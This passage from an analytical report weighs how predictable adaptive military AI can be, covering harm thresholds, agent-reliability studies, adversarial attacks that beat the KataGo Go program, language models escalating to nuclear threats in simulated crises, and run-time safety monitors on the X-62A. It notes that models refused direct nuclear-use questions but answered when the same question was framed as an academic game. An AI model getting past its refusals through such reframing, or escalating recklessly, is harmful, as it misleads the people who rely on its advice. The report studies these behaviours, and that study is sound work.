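| C: adaptive within limits | 88% | 0.1% | 880 successes, 1 harm |

With ε at 0.2%, the ministry has to reject B, and it chooses C over A because C succeeds more often. C adapts, so the requirement has not prevented adaptation, but the ministry gives up the extra four percentage points in success rate that B would have offered.

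If the ministry weighs harm against success instead, C still beats A at any weight, because it succeeds more often and causes no more harm. Per 1,000 missions, B has 120 more successes than A and causes 9 more harms, so it beats A if the ministry values preventing one harm at less than about 13 successes (120 ÷ 9). B has only 40 more successes than C and also causes 9 more harms than C, so it beats C only if the ministry values preventing one harm at less than about 4.4 successes.

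Any choice of ε implies a judgment about how many successful missions are worth giving up to avoid one harm. A ministry that sets ε at 0.2% gives up 40 successes to avoid 9 harms, so it acts as if avoiding each harm is worth at least 4.4 successes. If it had set ε at 1%, it would have chosen B and acted as if avoiding each harm was worth at most 4.4 successes. Suppose engineers can loosen C's limits gradually, gaining 4.4 successes for each added harm until they reach B. Raising ε from 0.2% to 0.3% then adds 4.4 successes and one harm per 1,000 missions. Economists call this rate the shadow price of the limit.

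Limits and weights still lead to different results when technology changes. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) explains why for neural network training. A penalty weight sets how much of one goal can be traded for another but doesn't limit the penalized quantity, so engineers can quietly relax a hard requirement. Suppose the ministry uses a weight of 4 and buys B, which scores 0.92 − 4 × 0.01 = 0.88. A year later, a company offers a system with a 99% success rate and a 1.5% chance of unapproved harm. It scores 0.93, so the ministry switches, and expected harms rise from 10 to 15 per 1,000 missions under the same policy. A 0.2% limit on the chance of unapproved harm would have ruled out both systems.

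A limit has weaknesses too, such as giving no credit to a system for being safer than necessary. If a variant of C succeeded in 88.1% of missions with a 0.2% chance of harm, the requirement would favour it over C, even though it doubles the harm for one extra success per 1,000 missions. The ministry can fix this by rejecting every system above the limit and then weighing harm against success among the rest.

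Officials must also decide what the limit applies to. If 0.2% is an average over all missions, the ministry can fly C on eight missions and B on the ninth and still meet it exactly. And ε cannot be zero. Boothby notes in a Lieber Institute article that if trustworthiness is an absolute, states should not buy any system that is less than completely trustworthy. That standard would exclude all three systems here, including the fixed one.

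The requirement is most damaging if C does not exist, because the ministry then has to use A and loses 120 successes per 1,000 missions to avoid 9 harms. For reconnaissance flights, this might only mean flying some of them again. It is much worse if the missions are attempts to shoot down missiles aimed at a city. Suppose each missed missile kills one person on average, and each unapproved harm kills five. Over 1,000 missions, A would lead to 205 deaths, B to 130 and C to 125. Without C, the limit would therefore lead to 75 more deaths than using B. In this case the demand for predictability does forbid useful adaptation, though a ministry might still reject B because many people consider killing someone worse than failing to save someone.

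The figure for B is probably also the least certain in the table, because B may no longer behave as it did in testing. If its true chance of unapproved harm is 5%, it causes 49 more harms than C per 1,000 missions, and it is better than C only if preventing a harm is worth less than about 0.8 successes. A ministry that weighs harms against successes therefore still has to predict this probability, at least as well as one that sets a limit.

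### Surprising the enemy but not the commander

Much of the case for unpredictable systems depends on surprising the enemy, and a system can do this without surprising its own commander. Suppose a convoy of uncrewed supply vehicles travels between two bases every day, by either a hill road or a valley road. The commander has checked the villages, bridges and travel times on both roads and accepted the effects of using either. If the convoy always takes the valley road, an enemy with one ambush team can wait there every day. If the software picks a road at random each morning, with equal odds, the team will meet the convoy only half the time, even if the enemy has a copy of the software. The commander can receive the day's choice in an encrypted message.

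The odds need not be equal. Suppose an ambush destroys the patrol 60% of the time on the hill road but only 30% of the time on the valley road. If the patrol takes the hill road one day in three, its daily risk is 20% whichever road the enemy watches:

hill road: 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.2; valley road: 2/3 × 0.3 = 0.2

With equal odds, the risk rises to 30% if the enemy watches the hill road. The patrol can therefore become safer by being unpredictable in a calculated way, and the commander can know the calculation.

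Researchers in automated planning have formalised the same distinction. *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (2018) describes a robot that hides its goal by following a plan that fits at least k possible goals. When it wants a partner to understand it, the robot instead takes actions that point to one goal. *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (2019) looks for a single plan that does both, and scores it as follows:

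goal difference = (goals the enemy still considers possible − goals the friend still considers possible) ÷ (n − 1)

Here n is the total number of possible goals. Suppose a convoy has five possible destinations. If the commander knows the right one and the enemy cannot rule out any of them, the score is (5 − 1) ÷ 4 = 1, the maximum. If the enemy has narrowed the list to two, the score falls to 0.25. A high score requires the friend to know or see something the enemy does not, so the commander's encrypted message matters as much as the patrol's route.

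Choosing randomly among approved options does not create new ones. If an enemy has two ambush teams and can watch both roads, somebody has to find and approve a third. A larger set of approved options reduces this problem. Feldman and colleagues describe how ships with the Aegis combat system prepare for a deployment. A board of officers and senior enlisted crew reviews the mission and puts together "packages" of automated behaviour. The captain can activate these packages, and the crew knows which one is running while the enemy has to guess.

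The limits can also help the enemy. If it learns that a munition never strikes within 200 metres of a school, it may park its launchers beside one. But soldiers who follow known rules have the same problem, so it comes from having limits at all and isn't specific to predictable machines.

### Does openness help the enemy?

Some scholars argue that openness conflicts with security. If everyone can inspect a model's parameters, the enemy can work out what it will do. Explanations and logs also give spies more information to steal, so a model that nobody can explain might be safer.

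None of the American, British or NATO principles requires a ministry to publish its parameters. The American principles call for "relevant personnel" to understand the systems, and those people can have security clearances. Opacity is also weak protection, because an enemy who captures a drone can show it thousands of images and record its outputs without needing an explanation of how it works.

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography, a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The patrol meets this standard because its random choice of road works like a key, so an enemy who steals the software still doesn't know which road it will take tomorrow. A target recogniser usually falls short because it has no key to change. Once the enemy knows which paint pattern fools it, the force needs a different model.

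Information about a system's weaknesses therefore does create a conflict. A commander can use a table of a recogniser's failures to decide where not to use it, but an enemy could use the same table to decide where to hide. Ministries can classify the table, but then fewer people can check it, and allies or legislators may have to trust the ministry's claim that a system is predictable. The conflict is more between predictability and public scrutiny than between predictability and military effectiveness.

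### When a fixed system becomes less predictable

A system that cannot adapt may become less predictable in its effects. Suppose an enemy jams the satellite signals that two drones use to navigate. The first drone has a fixed rule to hold its last heading. Its crew knows exactly what the software will do but, because the wind is unknown, has little idea where the drone will come down. The second drone compares the ground below with stored images and keeps correcting its course. Its crew cannot foresee its turns but can be fairly confident that it will reach its destination.

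A thermostat can keep a room at a predictable temperature only by running the heating at times that depend on the weather. If conditions change and the actions stay the same, the effects will usually change. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* warns that an AI system may meet entirely new patterns of data in a real conflict. The test results for a model that is no longer updated would then no longer describe what it does.

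A strict demand for predictable effects can require adaptation. System A in the worked example had a 0.1% chance of unapproved harm when the ministry approved it. If new enemy decoys raise that chance by 0.05 percentage points a week, A reaches the limit of 0.2% after two weeks and exceeds it in the third. A ministry that keeps checking the limit will then have to withdraw A or change it, while one that checks only at approval will keep using it.

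This argument does not show that the system must learn in use. If conditions change over weeks, engineers can retrain the model between missions and test it again. If they change within hours, a frozen model that responds well to new situations may be enough, as with the drone that compares images. Engineers can also make a frozen system stop when it no longer recognises its surroundings, although a missile defence that stops during an attack may be worse than one that makes mistakes. The case for learning in use is strongest when the enemy changes faster than engineers can retrain the model and stopping is dangerous.

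The system must also adapt towards the right effects. A thermostat can do this because it measures the temperature it is supposed to control. A munition that learns from its own strikes can often detect whether it hit a vehicle, but may receive no information about whether the people inside were civilians. It could get better at hitting vehicles while its effects on civilians became harder to foresee.

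### Is "predictable enough" too subjective?

All of these arguments assume that a ministry can say how much predictability is enough. In *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Conroy (2024), who wrote about advance control directives under the name Devitt, told a Red Cross and Red Crescent conference that what counts as predictable enough is probably subjective and depends on military objectives. She also thought that focusing on predictability was unlikely to reduce awful outcomes. Arguably, she said, people had meticulously planned some of the most shocking AI-enabled harms to civilians in current wars, and the AI had done exactly what they asked.

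Testers can check a system against a threshold without relying on judgement, even though choosing the threshold requires it. A town council uses judgement when it sets a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, and the police can still measure whether a driver exceeded it. Similarly, once a ministry has set ε at 0.2% for a defined kind of harm in defined conditions, testers can produce evidence that a system fails. Regulators in other fields routinely make such choices. The University of York's *Pyramid of predictability* describes the regulator's aim as setting a threshold of acceptable risk. In highly safety-critical fields such as nuclear energy, the simplest approach is to demand a very high level of safety.

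Military AI has not reached that point. UNIDIR wrote in 2020 that it was unclear how to measure and enforce appropriate thresholds, and *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* still lists how to identify when a system is "predictable enough" as an open question. The danger is greatest if officials choose the threshold after seeing the results. A ministry that badly wants B can decide that 1% was acceptable all along. It would have much less freedom to do this if someone who does not need the system to pass set the threshold before the tests.

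Taddeo and colleagues suggest basing decisions on the existing risk-management principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practical. Their threshold for acceptable risk falls as the impact of a decision rises, so a system that helps to choose targets would have to meet a stricter standard than one that orders spare parts. Even a system that meets its threshold must be made safer where that is reasonably practical, so the ministry would have to halve C's 0.1% chance of harm if it could do so at little expense. "Reasonably practical" is a matter of judgement too, and Taddeo and colleagues accept that their framework would not be sufficient alone. They also want standards and certification schemes for predictability, which would at least require officials to explain their judgement to someone else.

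Conroy's point about deliberate harm is harder to answer. If a commander intends to destroy a neighbourhood or accepts far too many civilian deaths, a more predictable weapon may only make the plan work better. Suppose 90 of every 100 civilian deaths follow from decisions that people made knowingly, and 10 from systems that surprised their users. Halving the surprises would prevent 5 deaths. Nobody knows the real proportions, and they probably differ from war to war. Preventing the other 90 would depend on the rules for choosing targets and on whether anyone enforces them. Predictability can help with enforcement, because a commander who had an accurate forecast of the deaths cannot plausibly blame the software.

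## How predictable have adaptive systems proved in tests and in war?

To limit the chance of unapproved harm, a ministry has to know how often a system causes it. Armed forces publish little test data, but researchers have measured how consistently software agents, game-playing programs and AI crisis advisers behave. There is also a detailed record of how the Patriot air-defence system performed in the 2003 Iraq war.

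### Are more capable AI agents also steadier?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, such as searching the web and editing files. Testers usually run it once on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks, and report the share it completes. That figure does not show whether the agent would fail the same tasks if run again.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by a group at Princeton University, tells the two apart by running every task five times. The group tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general research tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. It scored the consistency of each task's outcomes as follows, where p is the share of runs that succeed:

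consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent scores 1 if it succeeds in all five runs or in none, and 0.36 if it succeeds in four. The formula gave zero to every task with mixed results until four readers pointed out the mistake.

The paper concludes that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months while accuracy rose steadily, and that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The corrected scores on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* look a little better for the strongest agents. The four with accuracy above 74% score 0.81 to 0.87 for outcome consistency, while the ten in the middle score 0.55 to 0.73. The least accurate agent completes only 17% of its tasks but scores 0.80 because it fails consistently.

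Some of this pattern follows from the formula. An agent with 50% accuracy can score anything from 0 to 1, but one with 95% accuracy cannot score below 0.81. Agents therefore have to become steadier as they approach perfect accuracy, but how their steadiness changes before that is an open question.

The scores for how well the agents judged their own success are less encouraging. The most accurate agent was more confident about a task it had completed than one it had failed only 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A slightly less accurate agent did so 75% of the time. The agents also rated their confidence after finishing, which would be too late if the task involved firing a weapon.

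Several newer studies found that stronger models performed more consistently. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) had two models diagnose each software fault three times. The stronger model solved 7–8% of cases on some attempts but not others, compared with 32–36% for the weaker model, though its share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), the most accurate agent was also the most consistent. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) attributed about 54% of the variance in its agents' scores to differences between repeated runs of the same set-up, but found that higher-scoring set-ups varied less.

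Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, found no such pattern. They gave seven current models 100 programming tasks, five times each, and awarded partial marks:

| Model | Average score | Tasks with full marks at least once | Tasks with full marks all five times | Typical spread between runs, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 47 | 9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 36 | 15 | 7.3 |
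| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 25 | 1 | 16.9 |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2% | 4 | 0 | 10.1 |

The average scores of the top two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, do not differ by a statistically significant amount, but GPT-6 Astra's runs varied about half as much. A team that gets only one attempt would therefore prefer GPT-6 Astra, while a team that can check several attempts and keep the best would prefer Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Fable 5.1 varied most on individual tasks, yet its average over all 100 barely changed from one set of runs to the next, much as a munition's dud rate can be known without knowing which rounds will fail.

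These figures probably understate the variation. Vrdoljak and colleagues, who work for Toptal, a company with a network of engineers for hire, excluded and reran any attempt that hit a limit on steps or length. This removed 27 attempts by Claude Opus 5.5, even though an agent that only sometimes finishes is inconsistent too. They also chose tasks that current models find hard.

The choice of tasks may explain much of the disagreement. An agent nearly always succeeds at easy tasks and nearly always fails at impossible ones, so its results vary most on tasks near the edge of its ability. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied this by splitting a model's error into a part that stays the same from run to run, the bias, and a part that changes, the variance:

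error = bias² + variance

Suppose an old model has an error of 0.20, with 0.14 from bias and 0.06 from variance, and its successor has an error of 0.08, with 0.03 from bias and 0.05 from variance. Both parts of the error have fallen, but variance now accounts for 63% of the total instead of 30%. The successor's users see fewer failures, but a larger share of those failures follow no pattern they could learn.

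Hägele and colleagues tested models from 2025. In one model family, larger models had a lower share on easy questions and tended to have a higher one on the hardest questions, though the rise was noisy. In every model and task they measured, this share grew as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. A ministry that buys a steadier agent could therefore lose that added steadiness by sending it on longer, harder missions.

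A staff officer can ask an adviser the same question ten times and average the answers, which cuts the variance to about a tenth, but missile launches can't be averaged this way.

### Which kinds of variation matter?

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) ran six models on 19 tasks, 1,140 runs in total. The agents nearly always picked the same tools in the same order. They varied the details of what they asked each tool to do, but this had no measurable effect on success. Agents were more likely to fail when their choice or order of tools varied. The Princeton group, however, found that agents chose similar actions but changed their order. The two studies used different tasks, so both may be right.

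The Princeton group also accepts that an agent that always repeats the same sequence of actions is easier to audit but less adaptive. It suggests that users who value flexibility leave the consistency of those sequences out of the overall score. A force that cares about effects could do the same and count only whether each run ended within set limits.

Variation in outcomes is often concentrated in a few tasks, which makes it easier to manage. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that one model's results hardly changed on the typical task but changed a great deal on a minority. The model passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 of them every time, and repeating the tests showed which 12. On 50 tasks that several models repeated, the share with varying results ranged from 18% to 46% across models.

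Five repeats are too few to test a weapon, though. An agent that fails one time in ten will still pass five runs in a row 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The Princeton researchers also switched off random word selection where they could, so their agents may vary more in ordinary use. They did not test deliberate attacks.

### Superhuman Go programs and a simple trap

A very good test record can fail to predict how a system will perform against a deliberate attack. Go is a board game in which two players surround territory with stones, and by 2022 the strongest freely available program, KataGo, played far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, as described in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97% of games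 against a version with superhuman settings.

The attacker played Go so poorly that even amateurs could beat it. It won by luring KataGo into forming a ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo then failed to protect and lost. Letting KataGo examine ten million positions before each move helped, but it still lost 72% of games. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

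Suppose KataGo had first played 10,000 games against professionals and won them all. A statistician could say with 95% confidence that its failure rate against opponents who play like professionals was below about 0.03%. But its failure rate was above 97% against an opponent who had studied the program, and the statistician would have found no evidence of that weakness in the 10,000 games.

KataGo's developer began adding examples of the trap to its training in December 2022. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others. The retrained KataGo never lost to the original attacker. But after the attacker was trained further, it won 92% of games against KataGo with a slight variation on the trap. Another attacker won 91% with an entirely different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones.

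Tseng and colleagues then put a copy of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and retraining. After each round, it could usually beat every attacker it had met, given some time to search. A newly trained attacker still won 81% of games against the final version at a moderate search setting, although training that attacker took less than 5% of the computing used for the defence. Replacing KataGo's network with a different design also failed to remove the weakness.

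The variations look alike to a human player and are about equally easy to avoid. KataGo seems to have learned each example without learning the general idea. A military recogniser retrained on last month's decoys could have the same problem. Its test results would still look excellent, because testers would have only those same decoys to use.

The retraining did make the attacker's task harder. With a great deal of search, the final version lost 42% of games to the last attacker of the nine rounds. An enemy in war would also rarely be able to play thousands of practice games against a copy of the system, but this protects the system only partly, because Wang and colleagues' attacker also beat other Go programs that it had never practised against. In other ways Go favours the defender, since the rules never change and both players see the whole board. Tseng and colleagues' results cover versions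 of KataGo up to May 2024.

### When a better model makes a worse team

Retraining can cause trouble even without an enemy, because people learn a system's weaknesses and rely on what they have learned. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) tested this with a labelling game. For each object, a worker could accept the recommendation of an AI called Marvin, which was right 80% of the time, or work out the correct answer at a cost. At round 75 of 150, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%.

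The team did better when the new version made no new kinds of mistake, but worse when it made mistakes in cases the old version had handled correctly, even though the AI itself had improved.

The arithmetic is easy to follow with invented figures. Suppose a worker has learned exactly which 20 objects in every 100 Marvin gets wrong, and labels those by hand. The team then makes no mistakes. The update fixes 10 of the 20 but adds 5 new errors among the 80 objects that the worker has learned to trust:

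| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors per 100 objects | 20 | 15 |
| Objects the worker labels by hand | 20 | 20 |
| Errors the team makes | 0 | 5 |

The worker also wastes effort on 10 objects that Marvin now gets right. Someone could tell the worker what has changed, or the worker could find out slowly, though in combat that delay could mean hitting the wrong vehicles.

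Engineers can also train the new version to avoid new mistakes. The 2019 paper did this in simulations for three high-stakes fields, by adding a penalty for errors that the old version did not make. A heavier penalty preserves more of the old behaviour but reduces accuracy somewhat, and engineers can measure this tradeoff. In the invented example, the update keeps 75 of the 80 answers that used to be right. A ministry might prefer an update that is right only 83% of the time but keeps all 80.

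*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tried to improve the tradeoff by fitting the penalty to each user, since a new error matters only to someone who encounters it. In one test the average improvement was 12.7%, but it ranged from about 4% for some groups of users to about 60% for another. If a military crew changes every few months, an update fitted to its current members might soon no longer suit the crew.

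The labelling game was far simpler than work in a command post, and a trained crew may adjust faster than a worker who gets no warning. But the result requires only that users act on what they know about a system's errors and that an update changes those errors. A weekly retraining schedule would easily meet both conditions.

### Language models in simulated crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) tested language models as leaders of imaginary countries in nuclear crises. Each move had a value on an escalation scale that ran up to 1,000, which meant all-out nuclear war. Some behaviour was similar enough across models that a user could learn to expect it. All of them threatened nuclear action, and none made even a symbolic concession when losing. But they differed greatly in how willing they were to use nuclear weapons and in how much their level of escalation varied.

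In one simulated crisis, GPT-5.2 chose an escalation level of 950, a final nuclear warning. In another it chose 725, an expanded nuclear campaign. The simulation then added random escalation that raised both to 1,000, so someone who had forecast the model's choices perfectly would still have been wrong about how each crisis ended.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tests whether the language of a prompt affects such choices. In its scenario, two fictional nations compete over a resource, and only one has nuclear weapons. The researchers wrote the first nine rounds themselves and asked nine models to choose only the last move, on a scale from 0 (do nothing) to 10 (nuclear launch). They varied only the language of the prompt. The full title continues "Try Asking It in Japanese", which implies that the language mattered. If so, two allied headquarters could ask the same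 model the same question in different languages and receive different advice.

To separate the effect of language from chance, researchers also need to know how much a model's answers vary when nothing changes. Hägele and colleagues put each of their questions on AI risk to the models at least 30 times. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, responded differently in nearly every sample to a question about its own disconnection. Hägele's team compared open-ended answers using numerical representations of the text, which can differ because of wording as well as substance. Differences in wording would concern a commander much less than differences in substance, such as one recommendation to strike among nine to wait.

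Small variations can add up over a long crisis. If a model departs from its usual choice in 10% of decisions, and the departures are independent, the chance of at least one departure in ten rounds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The opponent then reacts to the unusual move, and the two sides may never return to the course the staff expected. Scripting the first nine rounds makes an experiment cleaner but prevents it from capturing how these variations build up.

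A ministry cannot use these games to estimate how often a model would recommend a strike in a real headquarters. Several models in the language experiment refused to answer when the researchers asked directly about nuclear use, but all nine took part when the researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game. A real staff would word its request differently, give the model real intelligence reports and argue with the answer. Simulations are better at showing that a behaviour can occur than at measuring its frequency. The refusals still show that the framing of a question can determine whether a model gives any advice.

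### Patriot batteries in 2003

The Patriot system's software followed fixed rules, with no trained model that changed from week to week. During the invasion of Iraq, it shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. It misclassified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the US Army Research Laboratory, Hawley (2007) counted 11 engagements by American Patriot units. Nine were successful against ballistic missiles, and the other two (18%) hit friendly aircraft. With so few cases, the underlying rate of such errors could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 52%, assuming the engagements were independent.

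The same two mistakes look tiny by another measure. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US secretary of defense, so Patriot shot down about one friendly flight in 20,500:

2 ÷ 41,000 ≈ 0.005%; 2 ÷ 11 ≈ 18%

Both figures are correct. They differ so much because there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. If a test had used equal numbers of missiles and friendly aircraft, the same error rate would have made about one engagement in 20,000 a mistake. Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, but the board judged them poorly suited to airspace full of friendly aircraft.

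Testers could have predicted this kind of error, because operational tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify objects it detected. Hawley found that developers had not fully dealt with the problem in later software and that crew training had not covered it. The crews therefore could not have predicted the error. The equipment that identified friendly aircraft had also done badly in many exercises, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

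Hawley describes a culture in Patriot units of "trusting the system without question" and training that consisted largely of drills. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills they needed to track aircraft.

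Patriot had also changed, although it did not learn. Over some 25 years, its developers added automation and its crews gradually went from operating the system to supervising it, but their training did not keep up. Each upgrade may have been small and well understood by the engineers who wrote it, but together the upgrades produced a system that its users no longer understood well enough.

Hawley and the Defense Science Board both recommended giving operators more control. More control would have helped only if operators also had better information, because a battery could have almost no access to other units' radar pictures. The board also warned that the data were often too thin to establish exact causes, so the case cannot settle how much blame belongs to the software, the identification equipment or the training. It does show that fixed rules are not enough to make a weapon's effects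 predictable.

### How the three kinds of adaptation compare

The evidence is best for frozen models. Testers can run one many times, find the tasks on which its results are inconsistent, and estimate how often it fails. That estimate holds for the kinds of task, the wording, and the mix of friend and enemy used in the test. It is a poor guide to how often the model will fail against an opponent who has studied it, so anyone reporting a failure rate for a weapon that uses a frozen model needs to state how hard testers tried to defeat it.

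Retraining between missions reliably removes known weaknesses but is much less reliable at removing unknown ones. It also outdates some of what the crew and testers knew about the old version, so the force may find the new version harder to predict even if it is more accurate. Patriot's history suggests that this loss of predictability can build up unnoticed over many modest upgrades.

There is hardly any direct evidence here about learning in use, since none of these systems changed its parameters during a task. In the Go experiments, retraining taught KataGo to beat attackers it had already met, so a system that learned during a battle might escape a trick that the enemy kept repeating. But KataGo needed a very large number of games, each with a clear winner, and a weapon in combat gets few attempts and seldom such a clear result. The labelling game suggests another problem, because one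 unannounced change was enough to mislead its workers, and a system that learned in use could make such changes every hour.

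## Can testing and built-in limits make an adaptive system predictable enough?

An armed force can keep a weapon from changing every hour by freezing its model before the mission. It can also test the weapon, limit where and for how long it operates, and fit it with a simple monitor that can override it. These methods can make some effects of an adaptive system very predictable, such as how low it flies or how many times it fires, but they help much less in predicting whom it will mistake for an enemy.

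### Freezing the model

Freezing an adaptive system means that the military deploys the same version that passed the tests. Engineers have to freeze more than the network, though, because a new camera or a lower confidence threshold for firing can change what a weapon does even if the network's parameters stay the same.

Freezing does nothing to hold the world still. The loitering munition with error rates of 1% in open country and 21% in towns averaged 3% only because nine in ten of its simulated engagements took place in open country. If the front moves and half take place in towns, the average rises to 11%:

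0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 21% = 11%

The munition performs as well in each setting as it did before. A force that had recorded its results by setting could have forecast the rise, but not how the model would handle an unfamiliar type of truck. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) points out that each decision to go to war typically involves a new enemy. That point concerns AI that advises leaders on whether to fight, but a target recogniser trained on the last war has the same problem.

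Engineers can add a check that raises an alarm when too many images look unlike the training data. The check is weakest against good decoys, because the enemy designs them to look ordinary.

### Limits on area, time, targets and engagements

A commander can limit a weapon's effects without predicting its actions, as with the uncrewed boats in the strait. For example, the commander can let a munition search only four square kilometres, for no more than 20 minutes, and strike at most once.

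In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) describe such limits as a form of human control exercised in advance. They have in mind fast defensive weapons, systems that an enemy has cut off from communications, and systems too numerous for one person to watch. Commanders can also set conditions under which the system must abort.

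Time limits help partly because a commander's knowledge of an area goes out of date. Suppose surveillance shows no civilians in the search area, but groups of them enter at random, on average once every five hours. The chance that at least one group arrives within t hours is:

1 − e^(−t/5)

That is about 6% for a 20-minute search and 45% for a three-hour one, so a commander who shortens the search makes harm less likely without improving the recogniser.

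Some of these limits are more reliable than others. A clock can enforce the limit on duration, and a counter can enforce the limit on the number of strikes. An area limit depends on the munition locating itself correctly, so false satellite signals may defeat it unless the munition has another way to navigate. A limit on target type gives much less protection than it seems to, because it depends on the recogniser itself. An order to attack only radars stops the munition from attacking a truck it has classified as a truck, but not one it has misclassified as a radar.

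Even if each munition is limited to one strike, a hundred of them can make a hundred strikes, and many may make the same mistake if they share a recogniser. The commander has to plan for that total or find a way to cap the group's strikes. The system must also be unable to rewrite its own limits, which was the concern behind the Geneva draft's clause on real-time learning.

### How run-time assurance works

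Run-time assurance enforces limits while a system is moving. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, explain the method, which in its simplest form has four steps:

1. The main controller, which may be a trained model or a person, proposes an action.
2. A monitor uses the system's position and speed to check whether it could still recover after that action.
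3. If it could, the action goes ahead unchanged.
4. If it could not, a simple backup controller takes over.

The monitor has to act before the system breaks a limit. In the tutorial's example, a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but no brakes can save it. The verified "safe set" therefore contains only the situations from which the backup can keep the vehicle within its limits from then on. For a drone that brakes in a straight line, the calculation is short:

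stopping distance = speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

A drone that flies at 30 metres per second and can slow by 5 metres per second every second needs 90 metres to stop. If the monitor takes half a second to react, the drone covers another 15 metres, so the backup has to start at least 105 metres from the boundary. At 20 metres per second, 50 metres is enough. If an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, the backup might be a turn or a circle that it can fly safely for as long as necessary.

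The calculation does not depend on how the main controller works, which makes the method attractive for adaptive systems. Hobbs and colleagues note that engineers do not have to verify the safety mechanism again when they change the main controller. A drone could learn during use and still stay inside its area.

The method has already saved a pilot. In May 2016, a student flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio. The jet's automatic ground-collision avoidance system then levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It acted because it calculated that the jet was about to crash, and it needed no information about why the pilot had stopped responding.

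### AI agents in the X-62A

The US Air Force has used the same principle to fly experimental AI in a fighter, the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 at the Air Force Test Pilot School in California. AI agents piloted it on 12 test flights in December 2022, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran one of the two programmes involved, Air Combat Evolution, which made 21 flights between that month and September 2023 (DefenseScoop, 2024).

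The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those 21 flights, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). That averages over 4,700 lines per flight, and verifying so much new code each time would have slowed the programme badly.

The aircraft's older safety system made this pace possible. The Air Current describes a set of "safety trips", first proven in the late 1990s, that monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the trips disconnect the experimental controller, stabilise the aircraft and hand it to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, called the AI agents "completely unproven robots" but said every test had counted as low risk, meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying. An official from the other AI programme credited the trips with letting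 engineers update an agent and fly it again within hours.

In September 2023, the X-62A flew mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second apart, leaving a safety pilot very little time to react. Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to switch the AI off during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but it does not show how often the agents came close to a limit, because the automatic trips are separate from the pilots' switch.

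The flights are good evidence that a fixed safety system can contain agents that engineers keep changing, but weaker evidence of how such agents would behave in combat. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) noted that the aircraft lacked real-world sensors and had not faced contested environments or uncooperative adversaries.

The Air Force has since added a real sensor, an infrared pod, and in April 2026 AI agents used its live data to carry out 27 intercepts over eight flights, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* reports that the AI also locked onto the targets itself, which humans had done in earlier tests. In a parallel programme that month, the school tested rules that stop autonomous vehicles from breaking operating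 limits set by their users, according to the official account, Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026) reports that by mid-October the aircraft was still being upgraded, including with a new radar, and that the Air Force had received more than 30 proposals for flights in fiscal years 2027 and 2028, having planned on three.

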